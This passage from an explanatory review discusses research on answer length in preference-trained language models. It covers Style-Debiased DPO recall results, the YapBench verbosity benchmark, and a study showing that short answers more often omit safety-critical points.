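However, one of the group's own examples suggests that some of the added length is padding. When asked for an email inviting friends to dinner, the SimPO model included places for the date, time and address and a question about dietary restrictions. The REFA model wrote a longer email with two sign-offs, a suggestion to add a GIF or emoji, and a note wishing the user good luck.

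### When the preferred answers are short

*Style-Debiased DPO* measures more directly what a model can lose when training favors short answers. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles, many of them stories, then used preference training to help it recall what it had learned. In each of the 52,582 preference pairs, the chosen answer was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own. In the multiple-choice half, chosen answers averaged 61 words and rejected ones 135. In the other half, the averages were 73 and 254.

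About two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually right. Plain DPO lowers their probability anyway, which also makes correct content less likely. Style-debiased DPO first has a language model check the rejected answer's facts. If the answer is wrong, training proceeds as usual. If it is right, the method swaps the labels and gives the pair about half the weight. Out of 100 pairs, about 33 then favor the short reference style at full weight and 67 favor the longer style at half weight. These effects cancel at the start of training, so mainly the factual differences remain.

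The researchers tested recall with 4,609 multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without seeing the articles.

| Preference training | Average length (words) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 56.2 |
| DPO, end of training | 15 | 54.6 |
| SamPO, end of training | 2 | 57.3 |
| Style-debiased DPO, halfway | 200 | 59.2 |
| Style-debiased DPO, end of training | 382 | 58.0 |

The prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, but the SamPO model gave only the letter of its choice. Halfway through training, the style-debiased model usually recounted the relevant part of the story before answering. It reliably answered 443 questions that the DPO model and the model without preference training both got wrong, but it got 303 wrong that both of them reliably answered correctly. When it was wrong, it often gave a coherent but false version of the story in the same confident tone.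 Its 1.9-point lead over SamPO is uncertain, because its best accuracy ranged from 56.6% to 59.9% across three training runs and SamPO was trained only once.

With more training, the answers became too long. The share that hit the length limit rose from 2.8% halfway through to 14% at the end. These answers typically stated a choice near the start and then repeated themselves, in one case using the same sentence 23 times. Among answers in the required format, those that hit the limit were right 44.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the rest.

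Preliminary versions of the method had a worse problem: most answers ran to the length limit. Swapping the labels lowered the probability of the short reference answers, including the token that ended them, so the model usually failed to stop on its own. The researchers fixed this by leaving the end-of-answer token out of the loss. The failure conflicts with Gupta and colleagues' account of early stopping, because lowering an answer's probability made the model less likely to stop.

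A further test suggests that length was not the main reason for the better recall, and that it mattered more whether training suppressed correct answers. The questions covered facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. With Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, style-debiased DPO raised accuracy from 68.4% to 91.6% while answers stayed at an average of 10 words. With Llama 3.1 8B, plain DPO lengthened the average answer from 6 to 40 words but lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%.

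### Prompts that need only a short answer

A short answer is enough for many prompts. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 such prompts for a benchmark called YapBench. It has 126 simple factual questions, 118 requests for one line of code and 60 empty or unclear messages, such as "help", that call for a brief reply or a request for clarification. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient, and they count how many characters longer a model's answer is. The benchmark score is the average of the median excess in each of the three categories.

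Among the 76 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score, at 23 extra characters. GPT-5.2 scored 87 and still ranked ninth. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter." DeepSeek-V3.2 added the planet's diameter, mass and composition, the Great Red Spot and a concluding summary. These additions were correct but weren't needed to answer the question.

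YapBench does not check whether answers are right, so a wrong one-word answer would get a perfect score. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts that need detail, to avoid rewarding extreme brevity. Until then, a low score shows that a model avoids excess text on easy prompts, but not that it writes enough on harder ones.

The cited user research supports matching length to the task. In a 2024 study of explanations for search results, Juneja and others found that people often preferred short answers for simple tasks and wanted more complex explanations only when the subject required them. In 2021, Chou and Hsu linked lower mental effort in chatbot conversations to more positive attitudes among users. Neither study tested length-corrected models.

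Long answers can also contain a larger share of errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes this mainly to models running out of facts they can reliably produce. Cutting the later part of such an answer may remove more mistakes than useful information.

A method can safely remove more text when the model is more repetitive. *Beyond Truncation* found that only 2 to 6% of the sentences in ordinary answers restated an earlier point. A small model stuck in loops could lose 68 to 77% of its tokens without harm.

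### Prompts where a missing point matters

Shorter answers are most dangerous when the reader doesn't know what is missing. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested this with 100 everyday decisions about, for example, health, money and safety. Each has two or three critical points that could change the decision or protect the user. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, without mentioning carbon monoxide. Cahyono compared ordinary answers with those from assistants that had a saved record of the user's preference for short, simple answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that missed at least one critical point.

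| Model | Ordinary answers | With the saved preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 23 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 14 |

Across several kinds of saved notes about the user, answers written with the notes missed a critical point 14 percentage points more often than answers written without them. Most of this increase came from the answers being shorter, since the difference was only 3 points at the same length. Between 78 and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

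These models shortened their answers because of a note, not because of length-corrected training, so the percentages don't apply to SimPO or SamPO. The test also relies on model judges and on lists that no outside experts checked. Cahyono found little harm to decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20 to 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition. But a capable model can fill gaps from its own knowledge, which a human reader may not be able to do.

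Shortening therefore helps most with single facts, one-line commands, unclear messages and answers that repeat themselves. It is riskiest for advice on safety, health, law or money, and for questions whose answers need several facts or steps. A single target length suits neither group well. When Gupta and colleagues trained models toward fixed budgets of 128 to 512 tokens, enforcing the budgets strictly lowered win rates. They note that a fixed budget can cut off answers that need more tokens and lengthen those that need fewer.

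Models leave out fewer critical points when they choose the content before shortening it. Cahyono had models list one to three points the user must know, then write a simple answer that included them. In one test, the saved notes described an anxious user who prefers short answers, and the question also asked for simplicity. Listing these points first reduced the share of answers missing a critical point from 68% to 44% for Gemini and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek.
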